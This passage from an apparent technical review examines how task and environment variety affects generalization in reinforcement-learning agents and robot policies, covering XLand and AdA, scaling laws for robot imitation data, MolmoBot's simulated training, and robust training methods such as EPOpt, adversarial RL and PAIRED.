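The test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven different co-players. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of these tasks. It reached at least 82% of the reference agents' score on nine tenths of the test, and its median was 112%. The reference agents came from earlier stages of the project, so the final agent could outscore them, and these percentages don't show how close it came to perfect play.

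Stooke and colleagues found that the agent earned reward on 95% of the test tasks, including every task that a human could solve. The tasks it failed were impossible, such as making an opponent pick something up. But this is a low bar, because a task counted towards the 95% if its goal was true for even one of the 900 steps.

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag and hide and seek. The agent averaged 585 points out of 900 on them. In one task it had to reach an object on an upper floor with no ramp. It threw things around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may have been a habit the agent fell back on when it had no solution. The agent failed at tasks that needed several ramps.

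The agent also failed when the target lay across a chasm. It fell in and stayed there; the training worlds had no inescapable holes. In another task, it had to lead a co-player onto a particular floor. The co-player always followed it, but the agent never experimented enough to discover this.

After 30 minutes of additional training, the agent could solve an easier version of that task. On a selection of the handwritten tasks, this extra training raised its average score from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. Agents trained from scratch for the same time reached about 9%. The agent evidently learned something reusable from its broad training in XLand, even for tasks it couldn't solve immediately. However, the study didn't compare agents trained on different numbers of tasks, so it can't show how much of this benefit came from variety.

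### AdA: working out the rules during play

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, using a new agent, AdA. They added hidden rules to XLand. A rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple pyramid when they come close together. Other rules are traps that destroy objects the player needs. The new version allows at least $10^{40}$ tasks.

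AdA plays the same task several times in a row. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. In one task, AdA has to hold a black cube, which it must first create from other objects. One hidden rule turns a particular pair of objects into the cube, and another makes a wrong pair disappear. If AdA tries the wrong pair, it can no longer succeed in that trial, but it can try a different pair in the next one. As with OpenAI's hand policy, only the memory changes, not the network's weights. LocoFormer's walking policy later kept its memory across trials in the same way, which let it remember its falls.

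AdA's memory is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. At each step, AdA combines the image, the goal, any visible rules, the last action and the last reward into one vector. The transformer's six layers can each use stored activations from the previous 300 steps. Those activations contain information from earlier steps, so in principle AdA can use information from up to 1,800 steps ago, the length of six of the longest trials. An ordinary recurrent network failed to adapt in these tasks. Adding attention to it, which lets the network retrieve particular stored moments, recovered most of the transformer's advantage.

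Large transformers learned poorly from scratch. After 22 billion steps, one with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million. Bauer and colleagues therefore trained a small teacher first. For its first four billion steps, the large student chose its own actions but also learned to match the teacher's action probabilities. The large model then clearly beat the small one. Unlike the teachers used for walking robots, this teacher had no privileged information. This method, called distillation, also helped a student the same size as its teacher, even after counting the teacher's experience, perhaps because the student avoided bad habits from early training.

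AdA's curriculum also selected tasks, and it had two versions. One compared the agent with a policy that did nothing. The other kept an archive of the tasks on which the agent's reward predictions were most wrong in the last trial, using this error as a rough estimate of regret. Both did much better than choosing tasks at random.

The main agent trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. This took about five weeks, including the time to train the teacher. Bauer and colleagues then gave the agent 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On more than 80% of them, it did better when it had more trials.

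Bauer and colleagues describe AdA's behaviour as hypothesis-driven exploration. AdA clearly uses what it discovers, but there is little evidence that it gives up reward to explore. Sacrificing some reward to experiment in the first trial can make sense for a player with eight trials, but not for a player with only one. AdA receives the number of trials as an input, yet its first-trial scores were almost identical in the two cases. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this may be the best strategy in XLand, or that training discouraged sacrifice because AdA could earn reward in every trial.

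### The comparison with people

One hundred people played 30 handwritten tasks after practising on 23 others. People remember tasks they have played, so each person played each task in only one session, of one, two, three, five or eight trials. This gave about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

Both AdA and the human players improved over the trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as the players did. The players could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. In one, touching or lifting two objects destroyed them, so the player had to push them together with a third object. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved a task that required delicate handling of eight objects on a high plateau, which the human players couldn't do, probably because of the controls.

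The human players also reported lag, so the scores don't reliably show who was better. The comparison supports the narrower claim that, after 100 billion steps of training in XLand, AdA can learn a new XLand game in about as many attempts as a person who has had a short practice session.

### What did scaling mean here?

Bauer and colleagues varied four things and tested the resulting agents on held-out tasks.

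| What varied | Values tested | Training steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer size | 7, from 6 to 265 million parameters | 75 billion | Larger models did better, especially with more trials |
| Memory length | 4, from 600 to 4,200 steps | 25 billion | Longer memory did better |
| Number of tasks | 2, 200 million and 25 billion | 25 billion | The larger pool did better, especially with the larger of two models |
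| Complexity of tasks | 2, an empty room and varied terrain | 23 billion | In the empty room, performance fell above 42 million parameters, but on varied terrain it rose up to at least 75 million |

The paper's abstract refers to "characteristic scaling laws". In machine learning, a scaling law is usually a fitted formula in which error falls as a power of model size or data. The researchers plotted the logarithm of model size $N$ against $-\log(1 - S)$, where $S$ is the score as a fraction of a reference, and found a roughly straight line. A line with slope $b$ on that plot means

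$$1 - S = c\,N^{-b}$$

for some constant $c$. The shortfall from the reference score would then shrink by the same proportion every time the model grew tenfold. With an invented slope of 0.2, a model that scored 60% would reach about 75% at ten times the size.

But Bauer and colleagues judged the line by eye and report no value for $b$. They say the model sizes cover two to three orders of magnitude, whereas 6 to 265 million parameters is a factor of 44, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude. The longest memory is seven times the shortest. Each point comes from one training run, and the larger models got more computing power. When the researchers gave every size the same total computation, performance peaked at around 57 million parameters. When they counted only the computation used for learning, and not for choosing actions, performance kept rising with size. A longer memory still helped after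 both corrections.

Two pool sizes are too few to establish a scaling law for the number of tasks, but they do show that a larger pool helped. The gain probably came from more varied worlds and games, since both agents had more combinations of them than they could use. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games to make 200 million tasks, while the larger pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. An episode lasts at least 75 steps, and the program played each selected task 30 times, so 25 billion steps allow at most about 11 million different tasks, or about 6% of the smaller pool.

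The complexity experiment also suggests that counting tasks is misleading. The empty room had 5,000 sets of starting positions instead of different worlds. Its task pool was slightly larger than the other one, yet large models gained nothing from it. This evidence is weaker because each group had a different teacher and a different test.

### A threshold in a much simpler problem

XLand is too complicated for anyone to calculate what an ideal agent would do. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied the effect of task variety in a setting where the ideal is known. Each task is a hidden list $\mathbf{w}$ of eight numbers. The transformer receives up to 16 examples, each consisting of a random input $\mathbf{x}$ and an output

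$$y = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. It has to predict each output from the examples before it. As with AdA, the weights don't change during the test, so the transformer can learn a new task only from the examples in front of it.

The researchers drew $M$ versions of $\mathbf{w}$ at random and used only those in training, with fresh examples every time. They then compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One assumes that the $M$ training tasks are the only tasks in existence. It estimates $\mathbf{w}$ as a weighted average of them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

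$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, \mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)\top}\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\Big)$$

The other, ridge regression, allows for any $\mathbf{w}$ from the full normal distribution:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (\mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{X} + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^\top \mathbf{y}$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ collect the examples so far.

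Suppose the only training tasks in a one-dimensional regression problem have slopes of 1 and 3, and the new task has a slope of 5. After four noiseless examples at $x = 1$, the predictor limited to the training tasks estimates a slope of 3, and more examples won't change that. Ridge regression estimates 4.7 and gets closer to 5 with every example.

Raventós and colleagues measured the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of each ideal predictor. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer predicted as if no other tasks existed, and it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. To locate the threshold, they trained the transformer on more examples of the same tasks. Below the threshold, the extra examples made it specialize further in the training tasks, while above it they brought its predictions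 closer to ridge regression and improved its performance on new tasks. For their main model, the threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

The best possible predictor on the training distribution has a prior that covers only the $M$ training tasks, so a network that matched it perfectly would fail on new tasks. The transformer generalizes because it falls short of this optimum. This qualifies the earlier finding by Mikulik and colleagues that trained recurrent networks closely match the Bayes-optimal agent for their training distribution. When there are enough tasks, a general method seems easier to learn than thousands of individual tasks.

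The threshold also rose with network size, from about 2,900 tasks for a small transformer to more than 16,000 for the main one. Larger networks can apparently memorize more tasks before they need a general method. That may be why AdA's larger model benefited more from the larger task pool. These numbers don't apply to robots or games, because the threshold also changed with the number of dimensions and with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

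### Outside the generator

One objection to all these results is that the test tasks resemble the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues drew both from the same normal distribution. XLand's held-out games use the same tiles, objects, controls and physics as its training games, and even the handwritten tasks run in the same simulator. High scores show that an agent can handle new combinations of familiar parts. The failures at the chasm and with the pushing tool suggest that it becomes unreliable when a task breaks a pattern that held throughout training. DeepMind tested the agents in both of its studies only inside XLand.

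Outside researchers can now study such questions with less compute. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is an open-source version of the idea that uses simple grid worlds instead of 3D physics. It offers millions of ready-made tasks and runs millions of steps per second during training. The tasks were challenging for the paper's baseline agents. However, results from a grid world can't confirm AdA's results in 3D.

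*Kinetix* (2024) is closer to robotics, with a program that generates tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks from shapes, joints and motors. Its agent could solve some levels designed by people without having trained on them, and training it further on a difficult level worked better than training from scratch. These levels are a harder test than new random ones because people design them with a purpose, though the physics engine is the same. LocoFormer provides similar evidence for walking, since it trained on random bodies and transferred to existing robots.

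The broadest recent tests use agents that start from a large pretrained model. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built on Google's Gemini model, that follows instructions in many 3D video games, including some it hadn't trained on. DeepMind also placed the agent in worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive scene from a text description or an image. These games and scenes don't share a single handwritten generator, which partly answers the objection.

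SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, which makes the effect of task variety harder to isolate. Gemini had already learned from vast amounts of text and images, so the agent may recognize a campfire or a ladder in a new game because of that training rather than the games it trained on. Separating the two effects would require comparing agents that start from the same model but train on different numbers of games. In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and noted that earlier attempts to train one system on several games hadn't succeeded. He was open-minded about its usefulness for robots, but said that the real world is both harder and easier than video games.

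## How does transfer grow with the number of scenes, objects and robot bodies?

DeepMind trained AdA on task pools of only two sizes, which is too few to show how quickly performance improves as variety increases. Measuring this requires several training sets that differ only in variety. Suppose a team builds three sets, each with 1,600 demonstrations of a robot clearing a table. The first has 200 from each of 8 kitchens, the second has 100 from each of 16, and the third has 50 from each of 32. The team then trains one policy on each set and tests all three in new kitchens. Because the sets are the same size, a consistent improvement from the first to the third suggests that the number of kitchens made the difference. If the team had instead recorded 200 demonstrations in every kitchen, the sets with more kitchens would also contain more data, and the team couldn't tell which of the two caused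 the improvement.

Researchers often summarize such a curve with a power law, the form that Bauer and colleagues used for AdA's model size:

$$E(n) = \beta\, n^{-a}$$

Here $E$ is the error, such as the failure rate in new kitchens, $n$ is the number of training kitchens, and $\beta$ is the predicted error after training in one kitchen. The exponent $a$ sets how fast the error falls. Halving the error takes $2^{1/a}$ times as many kitchens, which is four times as many if $a = 0.5$ and 16 times as many if $a = 0.25$. With $a = 0.5$, a policy that fails 40% of the time after training in 10 kitchens would fail 20% of the time with 40, 10% with 160 and 5% with 640.

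### Real rooms and real objects

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured such curves without a simulator. People demonstrated tasks with a hand-held gripper, and a policy for a robot arm learned to imitate them. In one task, the robot goes through the motion of pouring from a capped bottle into a mug, then sets the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

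The researchers varied the objects in a single room, then the rooms with a single object, then both together. In each case they used 1 to 32 objects or rooms, with up to 120 demonstrations for each. Testers scored the policies from 0 to 1 in unfamiliar rooms or with unfamiliar objects. They ran the policies in shuffled order so that they didn't know which one they were scoring.

The error is 1 minus the score. Fitting a power law to the published scores gives these exponents:

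| What varied | Exponent, pouring | Exponent, mouse | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.7 times for both |
| Rooms | 0.84 | 0.47 | 2.3 times for pouring, 4.4 for the mouse |
| Rooms and objects together | 0.58 | 0.68 | 3.3 times for pouring, 2.8 for the mouse |

These exponents are fairly steep. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), a meta-analysis of 327 papers, gives typical exponents of about 0.36 for real-robot data and 0.30 for simulated data, which would mean that halving the error takes roughly seven and ten times as much data, respectively. However, the meta-analysis's exponents are for the amount of data, not the number of distinct rooms, and they include only results that a power law fitted reasonably well.

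The Tsinghua team's scores also rose when a similar total number of demonstrations came from more pairs of rooms and objects. With about 900 pouring demonstrations, the score was 0.63 from 8 pairs, 0.77 from 16 and 0.84 from 32. For the mouse task, the scores were 0.56, 0.84 and 0.87. Recording four times as many demonstrations in the same 32 pairs added much less, raising pouring from 0.84 to 0.88 and the mouse task from 0.87 to 0.92.

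Adding more room-object pairs helps only if each pair still has enough demonstrations. With about 230 pouring demonstrations in total, the score peaked at 0.69 with 8 pairs and fell to 0.58 with 32, when each pair had about seven demonstrations. The researchers recommend about 50 demonstrations per pair. They also recommend using one object per room, because extra objects in the same room stopped helping once there were 16 rooms. They tested this approach on two new tasks, using demonstrations that four people recorded in an afternoon. The resulting policies folded towels in 87.5% of trials and unplugged chargers in 90%, all in unfamiliar rooms.

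The evidence for the power law is weaker than the evidence for the advantage of variety. Each fit uses only six points, and the points for the mouse bend away from the line. That fit implies that doubling the number of pairs cuts the error by 38%, but going from 16 pairs to 32 cut it by 62%. The researchers use the fit to predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, but they did not test this prediction. About 140 pairs would be enough if the error kept falling as fast as it did in the last doubling. If some errors would remain however many rooms the team added, 0.99 might be unreachable.

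The curves also depend on pretraining. The network's image encoder was pretrained on a large collection of ordinary images. A network of the same design without that pretraining scored 0.03 on pouring, compared with 0.90 for the pretrained one.

### A thousand robot bodies

Variety can also come from the robot's own body. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 quadrupeds and 332 hexapods (six-legged robots). The robots differed in the sizes of their body parts, the number of knees per leg and the range of their joints. The study used 817 of them for training and kept the rest for testing.

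Each training robot first learned to walk with its own policy, using reinforcement learning. A single network then learned to imitate all these policies. It can control bodies with different numbers of joints because it processes the joints one by one, along with a description of each. LocoFormer instead has to infer from experience what body it is controlling.

When the researchers trained on quadrupeds, hexapods and humanoids together, the average reward on unfamiliar bodies rose from 18 with 5% of the training robots to nearly 30 with all of them. When they trained on each kind separately, quadrupeds and hexapods stopped improving at around 100 bodies, while humanoids kept improving up to the full set, probably because they are harder to balance.

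More bodies also meant more recordings, so the researchers tested the effect of recordings alone. They kept only 5% of the bodies, about 40, and varied the number of recordings from each. Performance came close to its peak with a fifth of the recordings, so more data on the same few robots couldn't replace new bodies.

The policy trained on all 817 bodies also ran on two real robots that weren't in the training set. A Unitree Go2 quadruped walked on grass, gravel and cobblestones, and it kept walking, with a limp, after the researchers restricted one knee. A Unitree H1 humanoid walked on flat mats in a laboratory, but the policy transferred less well to it. The researchers demonstrated the walking but reported no success rates. They didn't test policies trained on fewer bodies on the real robots, so the curve describes only simulation, where all the walking was on flat ground.

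### MolmoBot's simulated houses

Real rooms are slow to collect, whereas a program can generate simulated ones by the thousand. Deshpande, Guru and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoB0T*, tested whether that variety is enough without any data from real robots. Their system, MolmoBot, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The training data come from a program that repeats four steps:

1. It picks one of more than 200,000 ready-made indoor scenes from MolmoSpaces, an open collection of simulated houses and objects, and adds items for the robot to handle.
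2. It randomizes the lights, surface textures, friction, camera positions and the robot's starting pose.
3. A scripted planner, which knows where everything is, picks a stored grasp that the arm can reach without a collision. It then approaches, grasps, lifts and places the object. The program adds small errors to the commands, so that the recordings include slight departures from the ideal path.
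4. If the object slips, the planner tries again, up to three times. The program discards episodes that still fail.

MolmoBot's simulated dataset contains 1.7 million demonstrations in 94,200 environments, with about 11,400 objects to pick up and 9,400 receptacles. The demonstrations total about 5,700 hours of robot activity and took about 6,500 GPU-hours to generate. DROID, a large dataset from real robot arms, has 76,000 demonstrations from 564 scenes, but it covers 86 tasks compared with MolmoBot's eight. The simulated data therefore vary more in scenes and less in tasks.

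Deshpande and colleagues trained separate policies to see which kinds of variety mattered for picking up objects. They tested each policy in simulation and in 30 real-world trials.

| What varied | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, from 10,000 to 50,000 | 5,000 environments | Success rose in simulation and on the real robot |
| Object categories, from 10 to 100 | 50,000 demonstrations | Success rose in simulation but soon levelled off on the real robot |
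| Environments | 50,000 demonstrations | Little effect in either |

The two studies covered different ranges, which may be why this result seems to conflict with Tsinghua's, where adding rooms helped but adding demonstrations soon stopped helping. The Tsinghua team went from 1 room to 32, with up to 120 demonstrations in each. In MolmoBot, 50,000 demonstrations spread over 5,000 environments come to only 10 each, well below the 50 that the Tsinghua team found useful. MolmoBot's environments also contain several rooms, and the program changes the textures and lights in every episode, so even the smallest set may have had plenty of visual variety. Deshpande and colleagues say they may need to test fewer environments to find the trend.

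The real-world results are also too noisy to rule out moderate effects. A policy that succeeds in 15 of 30 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 31% to 69%.

### Was the comparison with real data fair?

In the main test, each policy had 120 trials at moving an object into or onto something else, split evenly among a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office. MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of its trials, and the strongest baseline, π0.5-DROID, succeeded in 39.2%. The developers of π0.5-DROID had trained it on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data and then fine-tuned it on DROID.

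The trials used a Franka arm in the DROID set-up, which was fair to the baseline, π0.5-DROID, but the tasks suited MolmoBot better. Nearly all of MolmoBot's data for that arm consist of picking things up and putting them down, whereas π0.5-DROID is more general. The test therefore doesn't show which policy would do better on a wider range of household tasks.

Camera position matters more. MolmoBot trained with an external camera at random positions around the workspace, but most DROID recordings use a camera near the robot's left or right shoulder. Only the kitchen trials used the shoulder view common in DROID.

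| Room | MolmoBot | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (shoulder camera) | 21 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Office | 21 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Workroom | 27 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Bedroom | 26 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

With the camera in its usual place, the baseline trailed by only two trials, so the kitchen results don't show a reliable difference. Deshpande and colleagues nevertheless write that MolmoBot comfortably outperforms the baselines in this set-up. Their case is stronger for a version of MolmoBot that receives only the current image, because it succeeded in 26 of 30 kitchen trials. They also cite a simulated test with a shoulder camera, in which MolmoBot scored 93.5% and π0.5-DROID 18.1%, but π0.5-DROID had never trained on simulated images.

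The camera may not explain the whole difference between rooms, because the rooms also had different objects and surfaces, and the bedroom trials took place on a bed instead of a table. Running both policies in one room with both camera positions would show how much the camera matters. Coping with an unfamiliar viewpoint still helps a robot that has to work in many homes, but it is a narrower advantage than a twofold lead in general ability.

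A cleaner comparison keeps the network design the same. Deshpande and colleagues trained a copy of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on their simulated data alone. It succeeded in 46.7% of the 120 trials, compared with 9.2% for the version trained on real data. In the kitchen, where the camera was positioned to suit the real-data version, the simulated-data version succeeded 16 times and the real-data version 6 times. This is good evidence that the simulated data suited these tasks better. But the data weren't the only reason for MolmoBot's high score, because its own network reached 79.2% with the same simulated demonstrations.

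The system did much worse at opening doors. A specialist policy on a two-armed wheeled robot grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two, though hardware faults interrupted several attempts.

### When more demonstrations stop helping

In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) used MolmoSpaces to train a humanoid to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. They generated 150,000 demonstrations, nearly every one in a different scene. A policy that imitated 5,000 of them succeeded in 40% of simulated tests. The success rate rose to 67% with 50,000 demonstrations and was still 67% with 150,000, even though the number of scenes had also tripled.

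Rayyan and colleagues blame the demonstrator, a scripted planner that walks, reaches, descends, closes the gripper and lifts in fixed phases. The planner tracks its current phase, but the policy has to infer it from the current camera images and joint positions. This is a form of the imitation gap that Weihs and colleagues described, and demonstrations from the same planner in more scenes can't close it. The policy often tried to grasp the bowl from too far away. A short memory of what the robot has just done might help, but the researchers lacked the computing power to test one.

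They used reinforcement learning instead. The program starts eight attempts from exactly the same position and gives each a reward $R_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. It scores each attempt against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the program drops the group.

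This raised success in simulation from 67% to 83%. On a real Unitree G1, in unfamiliar rooms and without real training data, success rose from 17 to 22 of 30 trials, a difference that chance could easily produce. The simulated gain is more convincing, although the researchers chose the best version of each policy using the same 100 test situations they scored it on, which probably makes both scores somewhat too high.

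A large set of demonstrations still mattered as a starting point. The same reinforcement learning barely improved the policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations, whose success rate peaked at 42%. Rayyan and colleagues suggest that a weak policy produces too many groups in which every attempt fails. This explanation works only if the policy almost always fails from many of the starting positions. If all positions were equally hard, a policy with a 40% success rate would get a mixture of successes and failures in about 98% of groups.

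Scene variety also didn't make up for some design choices. When Rayyan and colleagues replaced the image encoder with SigLIP, the imitation policy still succeeded in 42% of simulated tests but in none of 10 real ones. Commanding absolute joint angles instead of changes in angle had much the same effect. Yet MolmoBot uses a SigLIP encoder, and it worked much better with absolute angles on the real Franka arm. The effect of these choices evidently depends on the robot and the rest of the system.

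Training on many kinds of object was harder as well. With 350,000 demonstrations covering all suitable object categories, imitation reached 40% in simulation, and reinforcement learning raised this to 62%. The real robot fetched several kinds of object but was noticeably less reliable than with bowls.

### Adding some real data

MolmoBot and FetchMan avoid real robot data altogether, but a team that has a few real demonstrations can train on both kinds at once. This is called co-training. *HyperSim* (2026) gives the usual objective:

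$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

Both terms measure how badly the policy imitates the demonstrations, and $\alpha$ is the probability of drawing a training example from the simulated set, so $\alpha = 1$ means training only on simulation. Suppose there are 10,000 simulated demonstrations and 50 real ones of the same length, and $\alpha = 0.9$. Then a tenth of the training examples are real, but training uses each real demonstration about 22 times as often as each simulated one. Lowering $\alpha$ gives the real demonstrations more weight but risks the policy memorizing them.

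*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding simulated data improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38% across two kinds of robot task. The simulated data helped even when they differed noticeably from the real data, and varied simulations helped the policies in situations that the real demonstrations hadn't covered. This supports using simulation, but as an addition to real data. Conversely, in Point Bridge, adding real demonstrations improved a policy that already worked without them.

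MolmoBot's results don't contradict this, because Deshpande and colleagues compared simulated data with real data, not with a mixture of the two. They fine-tuned π0.5 on their simulated demonstrations, which raised its average score in simulation from 10% to 36%, but they report no real-world trials of that version. The missing experiment is to train MolmoBot's network with and without a few hundred real demonstrations and run both versions on the real arm. Deshpande and colleagues expect that reliable use may require data from the place where the robot will work, including recordings of its failures and of people correcting them.

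This kind of data generation still can't cover some tasks. MolmoBot's program handles rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides, such as doors and drawers. Deshpande and colleagues say that soft objects and tasks involving complicated contact remain difficult, because the simulator has to compute the forces accurately. Each task also needs a scripted planner that can perform it, and for some tasks writing one is impractical. In FetchMan, a separate, fixed controller moves the legs, so the policy can't learn to brace the robot against a heavy load.

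Real demonstrations remain useful for tasks like towel folding. A simulator would have to model how the layers of cloth bend and slide over one another, and a planner would have to choose where to grip them. The Tsinghua team needed neither a simulator nor a planner because it had people fold towels in 32 real rooms.

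## Does choosing hard environments beat choosing them at random?

Most of the training programs described so far draw environments at random, so common situations dominate training. Suppose a policy earns a return of 1 in 99% of environments and 0 in the remaining 1%, where the robot fails completely. Its average return is still 0.99, and learning to handle the remaining 1% can add at most 0.01. If the same change to the network lowered the return by 0.011 in every other environment, the average would fall. Failures are also rare in the training data, since a batch of 240 random environments contains only two or three.

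### Four ways to score a policy

Suppose a walking robot trains in three equally likely environments: flat ground, stairs, and a path blocked by a wall that no robot could climb. The returns below are invented.

| | Flat ground | Stairs | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Fast policy | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Careful policy | 6 | 5 | 0 |

$J_\xi(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $\xi$, and $J^*_\xi$ is the best possible return there. Four common objectives rank the two policies differently.

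| Objective | Formula | Fast | Careful | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $\mathbb{E}_\xi[J_\xi(\pi)]$ | 4 | 3.7 | Fast |
| Worst case | $\min_\xi J_\xi(\pi)$ | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Average over the worst two thirds | $\mathbb{E}_\xi[J_\xi(\pi) \mid J_\xi(\pi) \le Q]$ | 1 | 2.5 | Careful |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | $\max_\xi\,[J^*_\xi - J_\xi(\pi)]$ | 6 | 4 | Careful |

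Here $Q$ is the return that separates the worst two thirds of environments from the rest.

Both policies score 0 at the wall, so they are equal under the worst-case objective. A program that chose environments to minimize the robot's return would always choose the wall, and the robot would never practise on stairs. Averaging over the worst two thirds works here, but averaging over the worst third would include only the wall. In the earlier gripper example, about 17% of the simulated objects were impossible to lift, so the worst tenth of episodes could all involve such objects.

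Regret, which Chen and colleagues call the gap, is the difference between the best achievable return and the policy's own return. It is zero at the wall because no policy could do better there. A program that maximized regret would choose stairs for the fast policy and flat ground for the careful one. It would select the environment where the policy has the most room to improve, which isn't always the hardest one.

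Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proves that this rule avoids needless failures when the rewards for success and failure are clearly separated. Suppose every success earns between 8 and 10 and every failure between 0 and 1. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible has a regret of at most 2, while a policy that fails in even one solvable environment has a regret of at least 7 there. Minimax regret therefore rejects the second policy, however rare that environment is. The proof requires that a single policy can succeed in every solvable environment, which isn't true of Chen and colleagues' row of doors, where the agent has to guess.

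### Training on the worst episodes

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained a simulated one-legged hopper on only the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of its episodes. Each update works as follows:

1. The program draws 240 sets of values for torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia.
2. It runs the policy for one episode with each set.
3. It ranks the episodes by return and keeps the worst fraction $\epsilon$.
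4. It updates the policy using only those episodes.

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, each update uses only the 24 worst episodes. Training this way from the start made learning unstable, since the policy needs some good episodes to discover how to hop. The researchers therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 updates and only the worst ones for the next 100. They then tested the policies across a grid of physical parameters.

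| Training | Mean return | Median | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One best-guess simulator | 1,710 | 1,323 | 414 |
| Random simulators, all episodes | 3,224 | 3,461 | 1,354 |
| Worst 50% | 3,122 | 3,430 | 1,196 |
| Worst 20% | 3,097 | 3,362 | 1,833 |
| Worst 10% | 3,063 | 3,286 | 2,848 |
| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,939 | 2,633 |

Training on the worst 10% of episodes lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Training on the worst 50% brought no benefit, and the worst 5% did less well than the worst 10%, perhaps because it left only 12 episodes, too few for a reliable update. Most of the improvement in the mean came from ordinary randomization.

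The hopper also handled a broad range of torso masses when training held the mass constant and varied only the other three parameters. It did even better when training varied the mass too.

### An opponent that pushes the robot

EPOpt can select only from the environments that the simulator randomly draws. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second network, the adversary, to apply forces that make the robot's task harder. They reasoned that many modelling errors act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a force opposing the foot's motion.

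If $\mu$ is the robot's policy, $\nu$ the adversary and $f_t$ the force it applies, the objective is

$$\max_{\mu}\, \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, f_t)\right]$$

The program trains the robot's policy against a fixed adversary, then trains the adversary against a fixed policy, and repeats. For example, the adversary could push the hopper's foot or both feet of a two-legged walker.

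Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated tasks. In four of the tasks, adversarial training gave a higher mean reward than ordinary training, even when nothing pushed the robot during the test. The fifth task, balancing a pendulum, was easy enough that both methods did equally well. They also report that adversarial training did better when they changed the robot's mass or friction for the test.

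The engineer has to limit the adversary's strength, because one that is too strong can make any task impossible. Dennis and colleagues showed this with a hopper whose adversary added torque to its joints. They gradually raised the adversary's limit from a tenth of the hopper's own strength to equal strength. Once the limit reached that level, the hopper's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

A policy can also adapt too closely to one adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to push back against a simulated wind. Without the wind, the robot still pushes and may become unstable. The proposed remedy is to train against several adversaries.

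Instability remains a problem in recent work. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can learn faster than the robot, which leads to excessive forces and unstable training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial training can fail to converge even in linear quadratic problems, where Fujinami and colleagues proved that ordinary randomization works well.

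### PAIRED: measuring regret with a second agent

Rewarding an adversary for regret would keep it from choosing impossible tasks, but calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains three networks: a generator that builds environments, a protagonist that the engineer wants to train, and an antagonist whose return serves as an estimate of the best possible return.

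1. The generator builds an environment, such as a maze.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
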